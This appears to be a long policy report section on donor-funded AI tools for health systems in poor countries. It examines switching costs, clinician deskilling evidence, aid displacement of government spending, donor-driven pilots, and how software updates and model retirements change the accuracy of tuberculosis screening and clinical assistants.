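Patient records are the most obvious obstacle to leaving a free tool. *Open Source, Open Standards, and Health Care Information Systems* defines lock-in as a buyer losing the ability to change software because the data is in a proprietary format or the licence is too restrictive. Even data in a standard format can be expensive to move. Large cloud companies set their prices so that putting data in is easy and taking it out is hard, according to *From biomedical cloud platforms to microservices*. Five years of consultation notes would cost more to move than one year's, so the cost of moving records grows while the tool is free.

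Staff training is another obstacle to switching, because staff have to learn a new tool's screens and warnings and change their habits. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish between learning costs and transactional costs. A customer who has learned to use two products can move between them without further learning costs, but a transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, recurs with every switch. A ministry that runs a second tool in a few districts therefore gets some of the learning done early, and can more credibly threaten to leave the first.

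Old routines also disappear. A clinic that adopts an AI assistant may stop updating its wall charts, let its rule-based reminders lapse, or throw away its paper registers. Malawi was able to use scannable paper forms while it replaced its HIV records system, but a clinic with no usable forms and nobody who remembers them would have to rebuild its paper routine during a crisis.

The engineers' work may not carry over to another model either. They tuned the tool's instructions to one model, so switching requires at least a new round of testing. Usage credits add to the cost of switching because they pay for development on only one company's model.

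Patient record software shows how the costs of switching add up. *A problem of Epic proportion* (2026) puts the cost of leaving Epic, the dominant American supplier of hospital records, at between hundreds of millions of dollars and more than $1 billion for a large health system. The money goes on licences, consultants, data conversion and redesigning how people work. Staff are also less productive while they adapt, and few specialists know the system well enough to manage the move. A ministry in a low-income country that changes its AI tool will face many of the same kinds of cost, and probably a worse shortage of specialists, though no clinic there will face a bill that large.

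The experience of a single primary care clinic is closer in scale. In *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic*, a participant said that the supplier doubled its charges when it moved customers from their own servers to a hosted service. The supplier also began charging for nurses and administrative use. The clinic spent several months trying to get a clear answer before it looked at other products. It then left, and its doctors expected to earn less because they were seeing fewer patients during the change. In the formula's terms, the supplier had gone above the clinic's ceiling, and both sides lost money.

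### Do clinicians lose their skills?

The main evidence that clinicians lose skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so finding and removing them saves lives. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The centres switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after.

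The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors would see no sign of a missed adenoma in the chart or the patient, so a decline like this could go unnoticed for a long time.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study. The patients before and after differed, the study included only 19 doctors, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly.

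The lack of a comparison group is a more serious objection than the difference in patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Without a comparison group, anything else that changed at those centres that winter could also explain the result.

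A Norwegian trial has since tested the question more directly (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

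| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before receiving it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but in the analysis that adjusted for which doctor did each examination, they lost nearly all of that gain when the AI was removed. By the test at the start of this section, they had relied on the tool without becoming dependent on it.

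The two studies may not contradict each other. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, and may have become less careful on the days without it because they were used to the help. The Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. A ministry whose subsidy has ended is in the same position, so the Norwegian trial is the better guide to a handover. The Polish study is more relevant to a clinic where power cuts or a poor connection keep interrupting the tool.

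The Norwegian trial has gaps too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing access to the AI. The trial had no group of trainees who learned without AI, so it cannot show whether the software slowed their learning. Slower learning would matter most in a health system with many newly qualified staff.

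Even the Polish result would not alone justify refusing a donated tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Three years of that gain would make up for about four years of a 6-point loss, if the number of patients stayed the same and doctors never recovered their skills. But if the AI brings no gain in ordinary practice, as with the most experienced Norwegian doctors, there is no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

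#### Nobody has measured this in a poor country

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in a low- or middle-income country. Korom and colleagues compared Kenyan clinicians who had Penda's assistant with others who did not, so their study does not show how well the first group would work if they lost it.

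There are some signs of over-reliance. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on training community health workers in rural India, describes earlier research in which these workers often assumed AI was infallible. In another study, many misread simple visual explanations of how the AI had reached its answer. A worker who trusts every answer has less reason to practise judging alone. Penda's clinicians instead ignored many good warnings at first.

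The danger also depends on who did the work before. The refugee camps in Chad had no radiologist to read X-rays, so the software there cannot erode that skill. But a nurse who used to diagnose pneumonia from her own examination could lose that ability by relying on a tool. A ministry could check for such a loss by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and comparing the results with those from before the tool arrived.

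### Does free supply make people unwilling to pay later?

A common objection to free distribution is that people come to expect the product for nothing. Two household experiments have tested this, with differing results.

*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (Dupas, 2014) reports an experiment with a new type of mosquito net in western Kenya. Dupas gave 1,120 households vouchers to buy a net at a randomly chosen price, from nothing to $3.80, which was about twice a farm labourer's daily wage. At first, only 7% of households bought the net at $3.80, while more than 60% bought it at $0.75 and 98% took it when it was free.

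A year later, Dupas offered households in four of the six areas another net, this time at $2.30 for everyone. Those who had paid $0.75 or less the first time were 7.2 percentage points more likely to buy, an increase of about half. They had slept under the net and learned that it was better than they expected. Dupas found no sign that the earlier low price made people unwilling to pay the higher one.

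Fischer, Karlan and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term subsidies and seller type*, found the opposite in 120 villages in northern Uganda. Marketers went door to door with a painkiller, a deworming drug or a zinc treatment for children's diarrhoea, giving the product away in half of the villages and selling it in the rest. About ten weeks later, a different company came round selling the same products.

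| Product | How much people had to learn | Change in later purchases after free supply |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller (Panadol) | Very little, as most people knew it | 9.1 points lower |
| Deworming drug (Elyzole) | Some, including unpleasant side effects | 12.0 points lower |
| Zinc for diarrhoea (Zinkid) | A lot, as it was new and effective | 5.3 points lower, not statistically significant |

The households' explanations fit the idea that a free product sets expectations. Among people who refused to buy, 10.4% of those in the free villages said that they or someone they knew had received the product for free, compared with 2.2% elsewhere.

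The Ugandan result is less secure than the Kenyan one. The marketers tried only once to find each household, and in the second round they reached about half of the 5,667 originally chosen. When Fischer and colleagues counted every missing household as a non-buyer, the effect was significant only for the three products combined. They also had no record of what people bought from local shops, so some households may have liked the free product and bought more of it there.

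Both experiments fit an explanation discussed by Dupas and by Fischer and colleagues. A free sample teaches people what a product is worth, but it may also make them expect a low price. What they learn increases later sales if the product turns out better than they expected and they can see that it works. People learn nothing new from a free sample of a painkiller they already know, so only the expectation of a low price is left to affect later sales. The differences between the three Ugandan products were too uncertain to confirm this explanation.

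Clinicians would learn a lot from using an AI assistant, but they could get the wrong idea of how much it helps patients. In a survey at Penda, every clinician who had the assistant said it improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The later trial did not establish that patients recovered more often. A nurse can easily tell whether a tool is pleasant to use, but would struggle to notice if it prevented one treatment failure in every 200 visits.

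#### Why a ministry is different from a household

A household that buys a mosquito net pays for something it will use that night. In a health system, nurses learn what the tool is worth, but finance ministry officials decide whether to pay for it. The nurses' support has to pass through several levels of administration to affect the budget, and officials may still choose to fund vaccines or salaries instead.

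Neither experiment tested what happens when a seller can take advantage of a customer. The researchers set the prices, and nobody had to move records or retrain staff to buy a different net. If a ministry learns during a free trial that a tool is excellent, it will be willing to pay more for it, as the Kenyan households were. If the ministry has only one possible supplier, that supplier can then charge a higher fee.

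The closest parallel between households and health systems is probably in their expectations. In a follow-up survey in Uganda, households in the villages with free supply were 13 percentage points more likely to expect similar products to be free in the future. Ugandan HIV officials similarly assumed that PEPFAR would come back. An official who expects another donor has little reason to put a tool in next year's budget. Gavi's rule that governments pay something from the start directly addresses this problem, since a country that already pays a share never gets used to free supply.

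### Do cheap and downloadable models solve the problem?

There are good reasons to think dependence on AI will be milder than dependence on older technology. Model prices tend to fall, several companies sell models of similar quality, and a ministry can download an open model and keep it. Increasingly powerful phones can also run AI offline (*Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, 2026). If the donor's company doubled its price, the ministry could switch to another model.

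Downloadable models limit what a supplier can charge because they give the ministry an alternative that no company can withdraw. The ministry does not need its own servers to benefit. When a model's licence allows it, any hosting company can run the model, so hosts have to compete on price. A tool like Penda's can swap one model for another, which makes this part of switching suppliers fairly cheap.

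But a falling model price does not reduce the cost of switching. In the starting example, if the price of the alternative halves to $100,000, the highest fee drops to $220,000. The ministry saves money, but it could still pay $120,000 a year more than the market price, as before. To remove that overcharge, the ministry would have to make its records, training and software easier to move.

Many countries would also struggle to run a model themselves. *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs* (Vota, 2026) cites a webinar speaker, Hannah Cooper Klein, who said Malawi lacks the computing capacity to run even a perfect AI tool for reading medical images. It also quotes the head of the African Telecommunications Union, who said in 2024 that all of sub-Saharan Africa had less cloud capacity than Switzerland.

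The claim about Malawi is overstated. CAD4TB, which reads X-rays for tuberculosis, can run on an offline box in the clinic and needs no national computing capacity. Vota's point is much stronger for a large language model that answers questions from 1,000 clinics at once. Ren's phone assistant doesn't need servers, but it gives weaker answers.

Skilled staff are the other constraint. Free patient record software has been available to ministries for years, but adapting it still takes technical expertise and money, according to *Contextual Barriers to Implementing Open-Source Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review covering low- and lower-middle-income countries. A ministry that cannot keep one engineer for its records system will probably not be able to maintain a language model either.

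The protection a downloadable model gives depends on whether the ministry could really use it. A ministry that has already run its assistant on an open model in a few clinics knows how much worse the answers are and what switching would cost. Without such a trial, a ministry would need months to find out, and its supplier can take that into account when setting the renewal price.

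## Do donated tools pull health systems away from their own priorities?

A donated tool can do harm even if the ministry could easily drop it, because accepting it may displace money or staff from work that the country considers more urgent. This displacement happens when a government spends less of its own money on health because donors are paying, or when nurses, managers and data clerks work on the donor's project instead of something else. Researchers have studied both effects for health aid, especially for HIV programmes, but no study appears to have measured either for AI.

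### Does health aid replace a government's own spending?

The best-known estimate, by Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, covers 111 developing countries from 1995 to 2006. They found that for every extra $1 of health aid a government received, it spent 43 to 46 cents less of its own money on health. The cut grows if the aid continues, because each year's budget starts from the last one. Their figures imply that about 60% of a cut carries over to the next year. A lasting increase of $1 a year would then reduce the government's own spending by 46 cents in the first year, 73 cents in the second and eventually $1.01 to $1.14 a year.

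A health system can end up with more money even when aid displaces a large share of the government's own spending. Suppose a government would spend $100 million on health without aid, and donors give $10 million. If the government cuts its own spending by 46 cents per dollar of aid, it spends $95.4 million, for a total of $105.4 million. The health system would lose money only if the cut exceeded $1 per dollar of aid. The long-run estimates are slightly above $1, but they are uncertain by about 50 cents in either direction. Displacement also usually slowed the growth of government health spending rather than reducing it. Low-income countries roughly doubled their own health spending over the period, to about $18 billion a year.

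Later studies also found displacement, but of different sizes.

| Study | Countries and years | Fall in the government's own health spending per extra $1 of aid |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first year | 111 countries, 1995–2006 | 43 to 46 cents |
| Lu and colleagues, long run | 111 countries, 1995–2006 | $1.01 to $1.14 |
| Dieleman and Hanlon (2013), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* | 119 countries, 16 years | 62 cents (90% interval 15 cents to $1.09) |
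| Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, following year | 105 countries, 2005–2019 | About 16 cents |
| Federspiel and Borghi, long run | 105 countries, 2005–2019 | About 50 cents |

The last two rows are a rough conversion into cents per dollar of aid. Federspiel and Borghi report that a 1% rise in health aid given through the government is associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending, both measured as shares of the economy. The average country in their data spent 2.2% of its national income on health from its own budget and received 0.36% in such aid, so the fall is about 16 cents per dollar of aid. They call the effect modest, and it disappeared when they measured spending per person instead.

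How the donor delivers the money seems to matter. Federspiel and Borghi found no displacement when aid went through charities or companies, and Lu and colleagues found that such aid was associated with higher government spending. Federspiel and Borghi point out that a government can only adjust its budget for aid it can see.

### Is aid really the cause?

Lu and colleagues worked with poor data. For low-income countries, 44% of the World Health Organization's figures on government health spending were missing, so the researchers estimated them. These figures also matched the International Monetary Fund's only loosely, with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the two sets gave almost the same result.

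Lu and colleagues also calculated each government's own health spending by subtracting aid from total public spending on health, which can introduce an error. If donors report $20 million in aid but only $15 million passes through the government's accounts, the government's own spending will look $5 million lower than it was, and the error will look like displacement. Lu and colleagues used a statistical method designed to correct for such problems, and the most lasting criticism concerns that method.

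In an earlier criticism, published in May 2012, Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid argued that a few unusual countries and questionable data had produced the result. They withdrew the essay within two months because they had meant to compare each country with itself over time but had published results from a model that did not do so. In *Retraction* (2012), they report that the correct model gave an effect similar to the original one.

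David Roodman made the stronger objection in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012). He accepted that countries with more health aid may spend less of their own money, but questioned whether the aid was the reason. Donors may give more to governments that spend little. Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out by using past values of their data to isolate changes in aid that were not a response to government spending. The test of whether such values are suitable becomes unreliable when too many are used. When Roodman used fewer, they began to fail the test.

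The researchers replied that their finding held up with new data and many other models. That answers doubts about the correlation, but Roodman had questioned whether it was causal. He also noted that if governments withdrew a dollar for every dollar of health aid, PEPFAR would not have put any more people on treatment, which is not believable. Governments probably cut back somewhat when aid arrives, but by how much is uncertain, and estimates above $1 per dollar of aid should carry little weight.

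### Where the displaced money goes

A government that moves money out of health may spend it on schools, roads or the army. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) admit in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* that nobody knows which. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite an analysis of aid to all sectors in which displaced money did no worse than money that was not displaced, as measured by economic growth, infant deaths and spending that helps the poor.

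Moving the money can also be sensible. *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* argues that donors' interests change, and that a government has good reason to shift its own spending from health to roads when aid for health rises and aid for roads falls. On this view, displacement lets a government protect its own priorities from donors.

Cuts within the health budget are more worrying. Lu and colleagues suspect that these cuts fall mainly on primary care, district hospitals and staff, because donors monitor the programmes they fund, but they had no data to test this. If they are right, a clinic could receive a donated AI assistant while losing money for the nurses and medicines that make the assistant's advice useful.

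Donated AI probably displaces little of a health system's own spending while it is free. Much of it arrives as usage credits, licences or engineers' time, which may never appear in a finance ministry's accounts. The ministry also cannot save money by cutting a service it was not paying for. The larger risk is that officials treat an AI assistant as a reason to hire fewer nurses.

The end of the subsidy could do more damage than the start. Dieleman and Hanlon found that governments cut their own health spending when aid rose but did not significantly increase it when aid fell. Suppose a government spends $100 million on health and cuts this to $93.8 million when it receives $10 million in aid. If it doesn't restore the money after the aid ends, its health system is left with $6.2 million a year less than before the aid began. The evidence on falling aid is weak, however, and the interval is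 wide enough to be consistent with governments replacing most of the aid they lose. The aid cuts that began in 2025 should provide a much better test.

### Do single-disease programmes take staff from other care?

HIV programmes provide the most evidence on staff time, because donors spent so much on one disease. HIV aid grew from $1.4 billion in 2000 to $11 billion in 2015 (*The effect of facility-based antiretroviral therapy programs on outpatient services*). In Zambia, external donors supplied 74% of AIDS funding in 2006 (*How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia*).

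Donor money for HIV created well-resourced clinics inside poor health systems. In Kenya, the number of health workers did not keep up with the extra work that HIV brought. *Integration of HIV Care with Primary Health Care Services* warns that separate HIV programmes may make the strain worse, because their clinics have better equipment and pay. In Nigeria, donors sent supervisors to the HIV services they funded, so staff there had to keep up standards even where other parts of the same hospital struggled, according to *Impact of global health governance on country health systems*. *Integration of HIV/AIDS services into African primary health care*, a case study from Mozambique, describes new, well-staffed HIV clinics next to crumbling primary care buildings as a common sight in Africa.

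These descriptions show inequality between services, but they don't show that other patients received less care than they would have without the HIV money. *The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services*, which tracked the amount of care, reports that when an HIV project supported local government clinics in Kampala, Uganda's capital, the clinics also provided more tuberculosis care, vaccinations, and malaria and skin treatment for children. It found no sign of harm to any service. Other studies conflict. A likely reason is that some projects strengthened clinics that everyone used, while others built separate ones and competed for the same nurses.

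An AI tool needs far fewer staff than an HIV clinic, but it can create work elsewhere. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, using X-ray software as accurate as in the studies that Abdi and colleagues reviewed. The software would flag 87 of the people with tuberculosis and about 2,570 healthy people, all of whom would need a further test. This could be an excellent use of a laboratory, since it would find 87 people who might otherwise infect others. But the same technicians also test for HIV and malaria, and the licence fee paid by a donor does not cover their time.

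AI could also return time to staff, which HIV programmes rarely promised to do. Cullinan reported from Davos that Gates wants it to make care much better and, if possible, twice as efficient, largely by removing paperwork. At the same event, Sands said that building the tools is the easier part, and that it is harder to train people to use them and keep those people from leaving for technology companies (Jerving, 2026, *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*). A ministry could therefore lose some of its most capable staff as a result of a successful project.

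### Uganda stops the pilots

Many small projects can also take up much of managers' limited attention. The World Bank counted more than 50 digital health pilots in Uganda and expected most never to expand beyond the pilot stage, because their designers had not planned for growth and the systems often could not exchange data.

In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry ordered a halt to new digital health projects that lacked official approval, according to Zere. The government wanted time to set rules for the field and to make sure public and donor money did as much good as possible (*A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*).

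The ministry approved only a handful of projects. One was mTrac, which lets health workers text weekly reports from their own phones on infectious diseases, malaria treatment and malaria drug stocks. It also gave the public a free number for reporting problems such as absent staff and stolen medicines. After a pilot in two districts, mTrac reached about 1,000 facilities in 28 districts by March 2012 and every government facility in all 112 districts a year later. By June 2015 about 4,400 facilities used it, including most private ones, according to *Beyond pilotitis*.

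The halt did not put the ministry fully in charge of the agenda, because a donor, Britain's aid department, had proposed taking mTrac nationwide within a year. But the ministry could now choose one proposal and turn down others, and mTrac met an obvious need, since a ministry cannot resupply clinics without knowing which ones have run out of malaria drugs.

The results of Uganda's earlier halt on pilots did not last. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda* reports that the country's 2013 digital health policy described most existing tools as isolated and unable to share information. The government later announced another halt, but ICTworks doubted that it would change much, given the earlier one. A temporary ban gives a ministry time, but the ministry still needs staff who can assess the next offers.

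### Competing donors in Cambodia

Health officials in Cambodia described donors as a cause of this clutter. For *Assessing the potential of wearable health monitors for health system strengthening*, Liverani, Ir and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people there in 2019, including seven managers from the health ministry and related bodies. One official said donors have their own agendas, protect the technologies they have developed, and often refuse to let the ministry build them into its systems. Another complained that many phone-based projects on chronic illness, two of them financed by China, were uncoordinated and had no funding to expand beyond the pilot stage.

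Each complaint comes from a single official, and neither concerns AI. They are still useful because the officials spoke anonymously, and ministry staff rarely criticise donors in public.

Cambodia's health needs had also changed faster than its information systems. Chronic diseases such as heart disease and diabetes cause an estimated 64% of deaths there, but the country built its health information system in the 1990s, when infections were the main concern. A newer system for patient records was supposed to capture 30 measures of chronic disease but captured only a few. Some of the money for new devices might have done more good if spent on these systems.

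Liverani and colleagues started with a technology, showing people a smartwatch that measures blood pressure and heart rate and asking how Cambodia might use it. They concluded that the best immediate use was in national health surveys, which require little from clinics. Using the watches to treat patients would have required training, internet access and a working records system. Asking what a tool is good for can produce a sensible answer, but it doesn't show whether the ministry would have bought something else with the money.

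### Which problems do the funded AI tools address?

Donors fund AI tools for several of the main causes of death in poor countries, including tuberculosis, malaria and childhood pneumonia. No study appears to have compared funding for AI tools with the burden of each disease, so it is unclear which conditions donors neglect. Cambodia's experience suggests checking chronic illness first. The comparison would miss the largest new programmes, because they support general assistants. Gates distinguishes "vertical" tools, which do one job, such as reading a pregnancy ultrasound, from "horizontal" ones, which help with any patient. Horizon 1000 is horizontal. A general assistant is less likely to tilt care towards one disease, because a nurse can ask it about diabetes even if its sponsor cares most about malaria. But it may put more strain on a clinic, because it needs an electronic record, a connection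 and time from every member of staff.

There is little evidence about who chose the tools. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI projects that governments start and pay for match local priorities better than donors' pilots do. It gives no count of projects to support this, but the claim is plausible, and the Ugandan and Cambodian accounts fit it. A fair test would have to compare the tools ministries accepted with those they asked for.

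### Rwanda as a test case

Rwanda is a good place to make that comparison because its government has stated its priorities. Ingabire, the technology minister, listed them in Davos when Horizon 1000 launched.

| What Rwanda says it wants | What donors have announced |
|---|---|
| Decision support for more than 60,000 community health workers, about 70% of whose cases are malaria | Horizon 1000 starts in clinics; Ingabire expects it to help community health workers too |
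| Less paperwork for health workers | A stated aim of Horizon 1000 |
| Predictions of where and when malaria will rise | Forecasting work in the Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership, for no named country |
| Forecasts of medicine shortages | No commitment for Rwanda at the launch |
| A national data platform to guide how the country allocates resources | Talks with Anthropic as of January 2026 |

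Horizon 1000 matches the health system's own priorities reasonably well, particularly on paperwork. The biggest gap is community health workers, who mostly work in villages, while Horizon 1000 is starting in clinics. If extending it to them meant buying a $100 smartphone for each of 60,000 workers, the phones alone would cost $6 million, or 12% of Horizon 1000's entire budget for four countries.

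A general assistant also seems unlikely to help much with malaria. Health workers can usually diagnose it with a quick blood test and treat it by following a short set of rules. In the Kenyan trial, Penda Health's assistant made no significant difference to malaria prescribing. A model that predicts outbreaks or impending test shortages in a district might help these workers more than advice on individual patients. Both uses are on Rwanda's list and don't require a language model in every clinic.

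Ingabire's list is not independent evidence that Rwanda set the agenda. She spoke on stage beside Gates on the day of the announcement, and she runs the technology ministry, not the health ministry. The Gates Foundation also funds the hub meant to choose "a handful of use cases" to expand. Sands praised Rwanda for being deliberate about its priorities, but his organisation is one of the country's donors. The best evidence would be a record of the AI projects Rwanda has turned down, and the government does not appear to have published one.

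Rwanda's history is more persuasive evidence that donated tools can support a country's own priorities. Batniji and Bendavid cite a detailed study in which the governments of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand raised their own spending on HIV as donors gave more. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that aid displaces less government spending when it extends a country's existing work. Rwanda had been building digital systems for more than 15 years before Horizon 1000, and had already used AI and drones to find and spray mosquito breeding sites. The new tools therefore at least add to an existing plan.

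### When outsiders fund what a budget neglects

A government's priorities can differ from those of its poorest or least popular citizens. Finance ministries favour spending that voters notice and seldom lose arguments to health ministries, as Lu and colleagues observe. Outside money can pay for care that a national budget would leave out.

HIV treatment is the strongest example of what aid for a single disease can achieve. In Kenya, the number of people on treatment rose from about 11,000 in 2003 to more than 138,000 in 2007, largely because of the US aid program PEPFAR. *Integration of HIV Care with Primary Health Care Services* suggests that spreading the money across primary care might not have achieved as much as quickly. Some of the money also helped other patients. Ethiopia recruited 35,000 community health workers to strengthen HIV services, and *Leveraging the lessons learned from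 financing HIV programs* argues that workers like these can also help with malaria, maternal and child health, and chronic disease.

The case for donated AI tools is weaker, because nobody has yet shown that a clinical assistant saves lives on anything like this scale. The argument applies better to research. A ministry with too few nurses should not have to pay to find out whether a new technology works, and a donor can afford a trial that fails. EVAH's grants are an example of this kind of research funding.

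It also applies to people whom no budget covers well. The Sudanese refugees in Chad are not Chadian voters, and if donors could fund only a government's highest priorities, the refugees might have gone without tuberculosis screening. The Global Fund ran its mobile clinics there jointly with Chad's government, which therefore agreed to the service even if it would never have paid for it.

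## Who checks the AI model after the subsidy ends?

An AI tool can become less accurate even if nobody at the clinic changes it. While a donor is paying, the donor's researchers or engineers may notice the decline. After the handover, someone at the ministry or clinic has to check for it, and a budget that covers the licence may not cover that person's time.

The simplest cause is a change in the patients. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, WHO recommends X-ray software for tuberculosis only for people aged 15 or over, so a clinic that starts using it on children has gone beyond the evidence. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by specialists in children's imaging, cites a chest X-ray model that was trained on adults and had an error rate approaching 50% when used to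 detect enlarged hearts in infants.

New equipment can have a similar effect, because a different make of X-ray machine may produce slightly different images. Treatment guidelines also change. Penda Health's assistant follows written instructions that tie its advice to Kenya's national guidelines, so if Kenya changed its first-choice drug for pneumonia, the assistant could keep recommending the old one until someone rewrote the instructions. Agweyu and colleagues published the instructions in full, so other health systems can read and adapt them.

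Engineers use the term "model drift" for a loss of accuracy caused by changes like these. The company can also change a tool suddenly by updating or retiring the model.

### New software, old cut-off

Software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis gives each image a score, often from 0 to 100. The screening programme chooses a cut-off, and anyone who scores above it gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. A lower cut-off finds more people with the disease but also sends more healthy people for testing.

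A software update can give the same X-ray a very different score. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three successive versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The versions distinguished people with and without tuberculosis about equally well, but their scores were on different scales.

| Version | Median score | Sent for a laboratory test at a cut-off of 40 | Missed at a cut-off of 40, out of 99 with tuberculosis | Cut-off that matches a radiologist |
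|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 27.0% | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 45.9% | 11 | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 10.3% | 33 | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its cut-off at 40 would miss three times as many people with tuberculosis.

Managers could easily mistake this failure for an improvement. The programme would test about 1,020 people instead of 4,550, and about 6.5% of the tests would be positive instead of 1.9%, so testing would seem more efficient. The only bad sign would be a fall in cases found, from 88 to 66, which a manager might put down to less disease in the area.

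An update can also cause the opposite problem, making a model flag more people who don't have the disease. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a South Korean product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. At the old cut-off, the new version found 17 more cases but required 570 more laboratory tests, an increase of 36%. It correctly cleared only 23% of the people without tuberculosis, down from 46%. Raising the cut-off from 0.217 to 0.480, on a scale of 0 to 1, made the new version about as accurate as the old one.

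Updates can still improve accuracy, so these results are not a reason to refuse them. The newer Lunit version was significantly better at spotting tuberculosis in older men with a history of the disease. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found that new versions of CAD4TB and a rival product, qXR, both outperformed the versions WHO had evaluated. The paper still recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

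Developers could help by explaining what they changed, because a retrained model probably needs a new cut-off, while an update that only makes the program faster doesn't. Fehr and colleagues write that developers treat this information as proprietary, and want regulators to make them disclose it. Codlin and colleagues write that so far only the people running tuberculosis programmes have discovered changes that affect accuracy.

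A programme that runs the software on its own offline box has some protection, since the version should stay the same until someone installs another. If the programme relies on the maker's servers to read its X-rays, it may not control when the software changes.

### How to choose a new cut-off

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* sets out a full research study for choosing a cut-off, with laboratory tests to confirm who has the disease. The main advantage of such a study is that it measures how many cases each cut-off would miss in the local population, since the best cut-off may differ even within one country. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of screening in Uganda, considers separate cut-offs by age and sex.

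Many programmes could not manage such a study. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe a quicker method that MSF used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read. The radiologists had sent 224 of those people, or 35%, for testing, so the team ranked the software's scores and found that the 224th highest was 27. They set the starting threshold at 25 to avoid missing people with TB.

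Within two weeks the software was sending 37.5% of people for testing. The laboratory could handle about 30 samples a day, or roughly 35% of the up to 87 people screened, so the team raised the cut-off for testing to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32. Over the whole period they screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

The last change probably led to some missed cases. At a cut-off of 28, 4.9% of the people screened tested positive, compared with 4.2% at 32. Chance or differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the gap, but raising the cut-off always means finding fewer people.

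The Manila method is cheap because it copies the radiologists' referral rate. But that requires radiologists, and places like the refugee camps in Chad had none. A programme that has already run an older version of the model could use that version's referral rate instead, if it kept the old X-rays.

MSF also paid to train a radiologist and a radiographer at the maker's head office in the Netherlands, and they then spent three weeks teaching staff in Manila. It bought an extra sputum-testing machine and hired a technician to run it, and later added another of each. A ministry would not have to repeat all this for every update, but it would need someone who knows that the cut-off has to change, and a laboratory that can handle the extra tests if the new cut-off is at first set too low.

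### The model from the Kenyan trial is about to disappear

Penda's assistant ran on GPT-4o during the trial. In February 2026, OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT, its consumer product, but kept it available to developers who build it into their own software (OpenAI, 2026). Clinics could still use GPT-4o in early December 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut down the two remaining dated versions on 14 January 2027 and recommends a newer model, GPT-6 Luna.

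OpenAI gave notice of this shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Under its policy, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline. OpenAI did not explain the shorter period in the notice. Some customers may be able to keep an old model running by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask the sales team.

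The exact model the trial tested is also unclear. Agweyu and colleagues call it the "May 2025 release", but OpenAI's lists of retired and retiring models include no version of GPT-4o with that date. If they meant the version dated 13 May 2024, it is probably no longer available, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026. A ministry that wanted to buy the same model could not be sure which one to ask for.

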